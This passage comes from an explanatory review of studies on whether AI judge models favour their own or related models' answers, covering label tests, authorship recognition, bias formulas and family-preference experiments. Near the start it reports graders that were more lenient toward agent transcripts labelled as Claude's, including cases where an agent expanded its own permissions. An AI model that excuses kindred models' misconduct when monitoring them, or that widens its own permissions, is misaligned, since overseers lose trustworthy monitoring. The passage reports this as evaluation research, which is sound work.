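Lehr and colleagues changed the label on the judge instead of the work, using one-line prompts that reversed GPT-4o's preference between GPT and its rivals. They also tested judgments about people. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4o for advice on a job candidate who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another. With its true identity, GPT-4o gave the candidate 5.17 for praising GPT and 4.98 for praising Gemini. With a Gemini identity, it gave 5.05 and 5.12.

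The results for chief executives separate reputation from identity better than the blog test does. In the word-matching task, where 0.5 means no preference, GPT-4o scored 0.38 for OpenAI's Sam Altman against Google's Sundar Pichai when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, so it still favored Pichai. When the prompt gave it the rival's identity, Altman's score dropped to 0.09. The assigned identity had a large effect, but GPT-4o already preferred Pichai.

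Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. Under its true identity, it still rated a medical chatbot running on Claude as slightly safer than one running on Gemini, 4.10 to 3.96. When it was assigned a Claude identity, the gap grew to 4.09 against 3.72, so the identity again shifted the ratings toward the assigned model without fully determining them.

None of these tasks involved grading a rival's work. Anthropic has good reason to test this kind of grading because it uses Claude models to review the behavior of other Claude models. In April 2026, it described an experiment in which Claude models graded records of an AI agent at work. In some records, the agent misbehaved, for example by expanding its own permissions. The prompt attributed each record to Claude or to another frontier model, but all the records came from one small Claude model that was not among the graders.

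Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient toward records labeled as Claude's, especially when reminded in the system prompt that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points out of 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a clear but small bias of 0.1 points in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the results aren't entirely favorable to it.

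### A name in a filename

The newest label test used an even less conspicuous cue, the filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four without AI. Each document appeared under six filenames: one neutral, two with a person's name, and three crediting ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination 152 times, enough to detect very small differences.

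The average effects were small. Compared with a neutral filename or the name Sergey, an AI's name lowered a document's score by 0.09 points when GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges did not consistently favor their own names. Gemini scored documents 0.05 higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, while the other two scored them slightly lower.

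The averages hide much larger effects on single documents. Sonnet scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and an overview of Welsh junior chess 0.49 lower, but it scored an exam answer 0.75 higher. The difference for the fourth document was −0.09, which brings the average to −0.10.

The name's effect also depends on how the judge receives it. In a side test on the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. When Sonnet opened an uploaded file instead, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

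Popov's results seem to conflict with those from KAIST, where every judge preferred work labeled as its own. One possible explanation is that a judge may not connect a brand name with itself. Popov used the models through an API, and Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used that way, favored its own name only when told that it was ChatGPT. The words "your own selection" identify the work as the judge's even if the judge hasn't been told its name. The explanation would also fit Claude Haiku 4.5's greater leniency after a reminder of its identity, but nobody has tested it directly on Popov's documents.

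An average effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points won't make a weak model look strong, but it could change the order of close rivals. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were only 0.06 points apart in the five-model peer ranking from July 2026.

### Recognizing an author without a name

Removing the name removes the label effect and takes no extra work, but a judge may still identify the author from the writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They gave five models one text at a time, without a list of candidates, and asked which model had written it. The table shows how often each of the five named the right company.

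| Model guessing | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The three best guessers gave similar reasons. They associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and", and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. They rarely named the exact model, though. Even Fable 5.2 did so for only 10.7% of texts.

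This ability seems to be recent. In 2025, Bai and colleagues asked ten models to pick a text's author from a list of ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Identifying the exact model is harder than identifying the company, but guesses this lopsided would have done badly at that too. Blind judging probably concealed authorship better from the judges of 2025 than it does from the strongest judges now.

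A model that can name a text's author when asked doesn't necessarily do so while grading, or let the answer affect its score. It may also name the wrong author. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. If a Claude judge favored writing it took to be Claude's, Kimi K3 would benefit too.

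Popov's second experiment suggests how much bias can remain when the name is removed. It used 90 texts by models from the judges' own three companies. Even under a neutral filename, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own company's texts 0.55 points higher than their general quality and its usual generosity would predict. Putting Gemini's name on those texts instead of a rival's added only 0.16. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the two figures were 0.34 and 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own company's unnamed texts 0.28 points lower than predicted. The text itself affected these judges' scores more than the name on it, whether because they recognized the style or simply liked it.

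Hiding names is probably enough when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, which leaves little style to recognize. For longer answers, an evaluator can first have another model rewrite everything in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. This makes authors harder to recognize, but it can also erase real differences in clarity or introduce mistakes. The rewriter also has its own style. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, so all 90 proposals may sound a little like Claude.

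## Do models favor their own answers, or are the answers better?

Popov's results suggested that an answer's text can sway a judge model more than the name attached to it. Researchers mostly agree that judge models often choose their own answers even when the names are hidden, but they disagree about how often that choice is a mistake and whether the mistake has anything to do with the answer being the judge's own.

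### Recognition or familiarity?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on pairs of news summaries. Each model had to say which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. It also favored them more than their quality seemed to justify, since human readers chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time.

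The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. Across the different versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. This is the main evidence that models favor their own text *because* they recognize it, although Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

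The causation could also run the other way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to identify their own answer picked the one they considered best. A model that does this will seem to recognize its own answer whenever it prefers that answer.

According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether models can recognize their own text. But a model may respond differently to its own text even if it can't identify the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's predictions are less uncertain after it reads its own writing than after it reads another model's, even when both models were told to write like a pirate.

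That kind of reaction fits a rival explanation of self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) propose that judges favor their own answers because they favor predictable text. Predictability is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, the researchers found that four of six open models favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written the answer. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study.

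### When a 70% vote for oneself is fair

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. We can't tell from that total alone whether the judge favors itself. If its answers are better on 70 of the questions, an impartial judge would produce the same total, but if they are better on only 50, the judge has given itself 20 wins too many.

Even a fair total can contain a lot of unfair verdicts:

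| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Rival's answer is better | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

This judge gives itself 15 wins it didn't earn and misses 15 that it did, so 30 of its verdicts are wrong although its total is exactly right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the balance as

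bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − m)

where a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, h is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and m is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. In the table, a is 0.7, h is 0.5 and m is 55/70, so the bias is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

Some studies report the bias in the total and others report h, and the two can differ greatly. When Arena users preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the rival's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues report the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's bias. But their counts also show that users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons (87.6%) and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), so the bias in the total was only 2.3 percentage points. The total bias is small because users seldom preferred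 the rival's answer, even though GPT-4 usually chose its own when they did.

### Tasks with a right answer

Human votes are a doubtful standard of quality, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To tell justified votes from unjustified ones, the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

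When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution to a math problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. The figure for the largest Llama model was 95.2%. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges.

But on problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and its rival got right, Qwen still picked its own solution 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on MMLU. The 86% is compatible with the 96.6% because Qwen was rarely the one in error. If Qwen was right on 96 of 100 problems that only one model solved, and picked its own solution on all 96 and on 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of its votes for itself would still be correct.

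Repeated mistakes could explain an 86% rate without favoritism. To grade an answer, a judge has to work out the question for itself, and a model that makes a mistake once is likely to make it again. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as the 2024 paper points out that the same would happen if a person took a test twice and used the second attempt to mark the first.

### A panel in place of an answer key

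Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models instead (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Its *DBG score* is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give them.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B's. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and, if anything, it underrated its own answers. Llama gave them 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

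The panel is an imperfect reference. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, although the overall win rates were close (66% from the panel and 63% from people). *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert human annotations instead and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single style. When the untuned versions of two Llama models judged each other, the rewriting lowered the smaller model's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the larger model's from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting barely changed the content, so much of the original preference was probably for style, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

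Their result about size is less convincing. When Qwen2.5 models of various sizes compared their own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

But a very small model may not be able to tell the answers apart. Suppose its answers are better only 8% of the time and it guesses, so h and m are both 0.5. The formula then gives 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.42, almost exactly the reported score, even though the model shows no favoritism.

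### Another model's bad answer

Roytburg and colleagues found a way to check for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and swapped the judge's answer for one from another model that was also worse than the rival's. The judge then compared this stand-in with the same rival answer. It hadn't written either of them, so self-preference was impossible. The self-preference that matters is therefore the difference

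Δ = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the stand-in)

They applied this to the data Chen, Wang and colleagues released. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models again, with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival.

| Parameters | Picks its own worse answer | Difference from the stand-in (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
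| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

When its own answer was worse, the smallest model still picked it half the time. It picked another model's worse answer just as often, so it was almost certainly guessing. The larger models made far fewer mistakes, but a greater share of them favored their own answers. The correction reverses the trend with model size, at least in this family.

Roytburg and colleagues did the same with four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the stand-ins accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The researchers attribute that share to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Judges were about as unsure of their verdicts on the stand-ins as on their own answers, which fits this explanation.

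The 89.6% is an average, and some models still showed substantial self-preference. On math problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, but this counts reductions of more than 100% for several models whose self-preference fell below zero. Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong solutions by 20.0 points, down from 54.1, although it had only 20 wrong solutions to test. On MMLU, its remaining self-preference was 19.3 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 23.3. Both models were among the strongest judges in the study, so an evaluator would have been most likely to choose them.

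The 2024 result for GPT-4 held up worst. On the two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 17.8 and 22.8 points less often than the stand-ins. This weakens the original finding, but perhaps by less than the gaps suggest. The method ensures that both summaries lost to the same rival, but one could still be better than the other. The stand-ins came from much newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better.

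A judge's verdicts can be wrong because of uncertainty or favoritism, and the remedy depends on which it is. An evaluator can deal with favoritism by discarding the judge's votes on its own answers, but a judge that is guessing will also misjudge its rivals' answers.

### Answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a judge has no legitimate reason to keep choosing its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 requests from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders, and a vote counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. The bias is

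β = p − p₀

where p is how often the judge picks its own answer, and p₀ is how often it picks a designated answer when other models wrote both.

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

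These results are good evidence against the idea that every model favors itself. It is less clear whether any single model does, because the baseline doesn't cancel out a judge's general taste in style, as Yang and colleagues argue it does. Each answer in an outside pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a judge that was always consistent would score 50% whatever its taste. LongCat's 43.4% therefore mostly reflects its consistency, which was about 87% on the outside pairs. LongCat could have preferred its own answers simply because it writes in the style it favors as a judge, and other judges might have agreed with it.

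Llama 3.2 3B appeared fair, with a bias of −0.1 points, because it almost never made the same choice in both orders. It picked its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the designated answer in 0.7%.

The answers paired as equal are only roughly equal in quality. About half the time, GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points, the threshold for treating two answers as equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the researchers' sorting of pairs into equal and unequal 79.8% of the time.

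### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Most of these studies used models that are well out of date. The best recent test is *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study in which eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models hidden. The main measure is the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

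All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that, on average, the other models ranked its answers between fourth and fifth, while it ranked them between first and second.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also gave Opus the best average rank of any model, about second place. Its measured bias was 0.97 places, which is about the maximum possible, because an answer in second place can move up only one place. The figure therefore doesn't show that Opus is fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

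GPT-5.6 Terra's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Terra *scored* its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet *ranked* them 2.22 places higher. It was evidently a strict grader, and stricter with its rivals' answers than with its own. The scores alone would have suggested that it underrated itself.

The bias hardly changed when Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria (1.26 places) or revealed the names (1.15, against 1.24 for the same questions without names). The judges were therefore responding to something in the text. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its answers, or it may value something in them that the other judges undervalue. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so there is no ground truth yet. When seven judges disagree with an answer's author, the author is probably wrong, but the judges' agreement is weaker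 evidence because models share many mistakes.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reanalyzed 21,828 choices that five models made between a human's description of a product, research paper or film and a description by one of the same five models. After adjusting for how appealing each writer was to all the models, and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general, Żatuchin found that the models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points or more. The models' shared preference for model-written text was larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

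These two studies don't rule out a strong self-preference when current models compare full written answers, which is what most evaluators ask them to do. Żatuchin's models were from 2024 or earlier and never had to choose between their own text and another model's. A strong shared preference for model-written text could also make a small preference for their own hard to see. The blind test by Chae and colleagues, which also found no clear shared self-preference, used newer models but gave them no prose to judge.

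### Accepting a correction

A model that overvalues its own writing might also resist changes to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using tasks whose rules a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. They collected 85 drafts that broke a rule and paired each with a small edit that the program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another rule. They offered each edit to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and to a model from another family that had not seen the draft before.

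The models that wrote the answers rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the outside models rejected 20.4%. Self-preference would have made the writers reject more edits than the outsiders, but their rate was 5.1 percentage points lower (95% interval for the difference: −12.9 to 2.7). In 38 of their 39 rejections, the writers pointed to a flaw in the edit. One model objected that inserting a name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program could not detect.

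The result depends heavily on which outsiders the researchers used. Rejection rates ranged from 14% to 18% for the four author models, but from 9% to 44% for the outsiders. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models, because the strongest ones break too few of these rules. Accepting a correction is also different from comparing two answers, since a model could readily add a missing word to its essay and still rank that essay above a better one by a rival.

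### Are stronger judges fairer?

Findings on size and ability conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. A strong model gives itself few unearned wins because it is seldom wrong. In the math example, where a is 0.96 and h is 0.86, unearned wins make up 0.04 × 0.86, or about 3%, of comparisons. For the guessing model, the figure is 46%. The strong model is by far the better judge overall, but the less trustworthy of the two on a question it got wrong.

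Chen, Wang and colleagues say larger models show less favoritism, but the stand-in test showed the opposite trend in the same data. The stand-in test is more convincing because it separates favoritism from guessing.

Yang and colleagues found no dependable relationship between ability and bias. Thirteen of their 20 models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favored themselves, four favored other models and three were roughly neutral. LongCat did best on that test, at 87%, but also had the largest bias toward itself. Evaluators therefore have to test whether a capable judge is impartial.

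The evidence also conflicts on whether judges should reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models were less likely to back their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning, and that models trained for long reasoning did better still. Roytburg and colleagues, who used stand-ins as the comparison, found no consistent benefit. Qwen2.5-14B's excess preference for its own wrong solutions to math problems was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 with it. Both findings could be true if reasoning helps a judge reject bad answers in general but helps less when the answers are its own.

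Yang and colleagues had more success with structured scoring. They had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than give one overall verdict, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won the comparison. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favoring models by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Peer scores already leave out a judge's votes on its own answers, so structured scoring is most useful when a model has to judge its own work, for example when an agent must decide whether to keep its own draft or use another model's.

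## Judges that share a model family with a contestant

If Qwen models favor other Qwen models, a company with several models on a panel has an advantage that a peer score won't remove. Same-family preference is plausible because related models usually share training data and methods, so a judge may prefer their writing style or share their mistakes. It is also easy to mismeasure, because models from the judge's family may really be better than their rivals.

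### Four families judge one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge scored its own text, so any favoritism had to be toward another model in its family.

The researchers collected one answer per family to each of 194 open-ended prompts. Four answers make six possible pairs, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders:

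194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments

An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. A judge's *support* for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which left an average of 0.460 for the other three families. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the rest was 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. By this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased and the Yi judge is impartial.

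But the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544 on average, and the Qwen judge's score was only 7.6 points higher. Yi's answers averaged 0.421 from judges outside the Yi family, and the Yi judge's score was also 7.6 points higher. The two judges therefore favored their own families equally. The first comparison exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias because Qwen's answers were good, and it hid the Yi judge's bias because Yi's answers were weak.

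A little algebra shows why this happens. Write the support that judge j gives to candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is how far family c's answers are above or below average in the opinion of the whole panel, and g(j, c) is any extra support from this particular judge. The b terms add up to zero across the four families. The g terms add up to zero across each judge's candidates and across each candidate's judges.

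Now take one judge and compare its own family with the other three. Because the terms add up to zero, the other three families average −(b + g)/3, where b and g are the values for the judge's own family. The gap is therefore

(b + g) + (b + g)/3 = 4/3 × (b + g)

which includes the quality of the answers, b. If we instead take one candidate family and compare its own judge with the other three, b is the same for all four judges and cancels out:

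g + g/3 = 4/3 × g

For Qwen, b is 0.063 and g is 0.057, so the two formulas give 0.160 and 0.076. For Yi, b is −0.060 and g is again 0.057, so they give −0.004 and 0.076.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (points) | Gap within its own judge's scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
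| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The *lift* is the difference between the two support columns, apart from rounding. It was positive in all four families and averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The last column mostly tracks how good each family's answers were (correlation 0.95), so an evaluator who relied on it would have removed the Qwen judge and kept the Gemma judge, which had the largest bias.

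### What a lift of 6.7 points can do

Before the researchers adjusted for anything else, the same-family effect was 0.270 in log-odds, or about 47 Elo points (0.270 × 174). If two models were equally good, this would give the one from the judge's family a 56.7% chance of winning instead of 50%.

The lift is large compared with the gaps between leading models. Awuni and colleagues measured it against the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots using a judge model, as of May 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. They point out that lift and leaderboard win rate are different quantities, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale and doesn't show that family preference reordered AlpacaEval.

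The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers varied their analysis in 72 ways, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The average lift was positive every time but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. A rerun with the smaller models as judges, at full numerical precision, gave an overall lift of 6.6 points, but the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

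### Was the extra support deserved?

Comparing judges on the same candidate helps, but it doesn't show which judge is right. The Gemma judge might have detected merits in Gemma's answers that the other three missed.

Awuni and colleagues used human labels to test whether differences in answer quality explain the same-family effect. Three researchers in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. For the 248 of these that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, the same-family effect was 0.370 in log-odds before adjusting for the human verdicts and 0.382 after. Awuni and colleagues conclude that differences in quality, as people see them, don't explain the effect.

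This check is weaker than it looks because it was almost certain to pass. All four judges saw each pair, and for each answer exactly one judge was from the same family as the model that wrote it. The human verdict on that answer is the same whichever model is judging, so it can't explain why the related judge's verdict differs from the others. It would be more informative to see which side the humans took when the related judge disagreed with the others.

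*Play Favorites* is more useful here because it covers a wider range of judges and uses human scores as the standard throughout. The study, from Amazon Web Services, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers on qualities such as correctness, completeness and conciseness. Three trained people also scored every answer. Leaving out a small adjustment for each quality, the statistical model is

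score = a + d + k·H + s·own + f·family + e

where a is a constant, d is the judge's usual generosity, H is the human score and k is how closely the judge follows it. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers, "family" is 1 for answers by its relatives, and e is whatever remains. The family preference, f, is the bonus a relative receives over an unrelated model whose answer people rated equally good.

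The GPT and Claude judges gave a bonus to models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The bonuses were small, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so they could still change the ranking. The GPT and Claude results held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family.

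Human scores are still an imperfect standard. If a judge and its relatives both favor a style that people are indifferent to, a comparison with human scores counts this shared taste as family preference. It affects the ranking in much the same way, but hiding the models' names wouldn't remove it.

The two studies roughly agree about Llama, which had no measurable bias in one and the smallest lift in the other.

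### Relatives are easier to predict

According to the familiarity explanation of self-preference, judges favor text that they find predictable. If this is right, they should also favor text by models from their own family, which were trained on similar material.

Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. They averaged the logarithm of the probability of each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The average was −0.69 for answers by models in the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

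Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. The researchers warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Something else could make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing. Clear writing, for instance, may be easy to predict and also deserve a higher score. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

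### When the order decides the winner

In the same experiment, swapping the positions of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was lowest for the Qwen judge (42.1%) and highest for the Gemma judge (78.8%).

Random inconsistency can't explain a figure that high. If a judge prefers one of the answers and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts differ with probability

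2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first one with probability q names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 78.8% gives a q of about 0.88, so the Gemma judge behaved much like one that picks the first answer seven times out of eight.

Position bias can be mistaken for family preference. If an evaluator ran each comparison once, with Gemma's answers always first, the Gemma judge's preference for the first answer would look like a preference for its own family. Running both orders prevents this, but it also hides some real favoritism, because pairs whose verdict changes with the order count as ties. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They don't treat 21.1 as the true figure, since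 those pairs are a selected group and more of them come from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge. But the 6.7-point average probably understates how much these judges favor their own families when their verdicts don't depend on the order.

### Small, absent and reversed effects

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) detected no bias in newer judges. It tested how AI agents handle risky situations, such as a request to shut down every device in a house that has a security camera. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by majority vote whether each agent's next action was safe.

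Four agents came from the same companies as the judges. For each one, the researchers replaced the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and recalculated how often the panel called the agent's actions safe. The largest change was 2.0 points, and all four changes were compatible with zero. The closest groups of leading and ordinary open models differed by 12.9 points, so a 2.0-point bias wouldn't have changed the study's main finding.

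This is reassuring about AURA-Eval but a weak test of same-family preference in general. For three of the four agents, the replaced judge was the same model as the agent, so only the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests how a judge treats a different model from its own family. Replacing one judge in a majority vote of three also makes no difference unless the other two disagree. If they disagreed on a fifth of the cases, a judge would have to favor its own family by 10 points on those cases to move the panel's result by 2. The task may also matter, because these judges had a written description of the danger and answered a narrow question about it, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two essays.

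*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) reported a smaller experiment in which judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. Garg mainly studied models trained to have different characters, and found that a judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. Judges were no better at recognizing the character of the model that wrote a story when that model came from their own family.

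The evidence on Qwen is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared judges on the same candidates. Its Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model a win rate 2.8% lower than other judges did, while the Gemma and Llama judges favored models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that can read images, found that Qwen-based models favored one another in nine of 12 combinations. If favoring and disfavoring were equally likely, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Qwen's bias seems to depend on the version and the task, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a single figure.

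Judges may not favor models that share only their method of generating text. Most language models write one token at a time, while a *diffusion* language model refines a whole passage over several steps. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), two of six judges gave lower scores to models that use the same method they do, although five of the six favored their own answers.

The strongest sign that the problem persists in current models comes from the medical test by Ansari and colleagues. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of the two answers was the judge's own, so the researchers say they can't separate same-family preference from self-preference. But the averages suggest that judges favored a relative's answer nearly as much as their own. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher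 than the other models did. If they had favored only those answers, averaging in the relative's answer would have reduced the family figure to about half that, or 0.61, rather than 1.27.

### Relatives by training

Models from different companies can be related too. Developers often train a model on answers written by another company's model, or use another model to decide which answers theirs should imitate. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favors a contestant because of what the contestant learned from training data the judge helped produce. Awuni and colleagues distinguish this from what they measured, because it arises during a contestant's training and can occur between models from different families.

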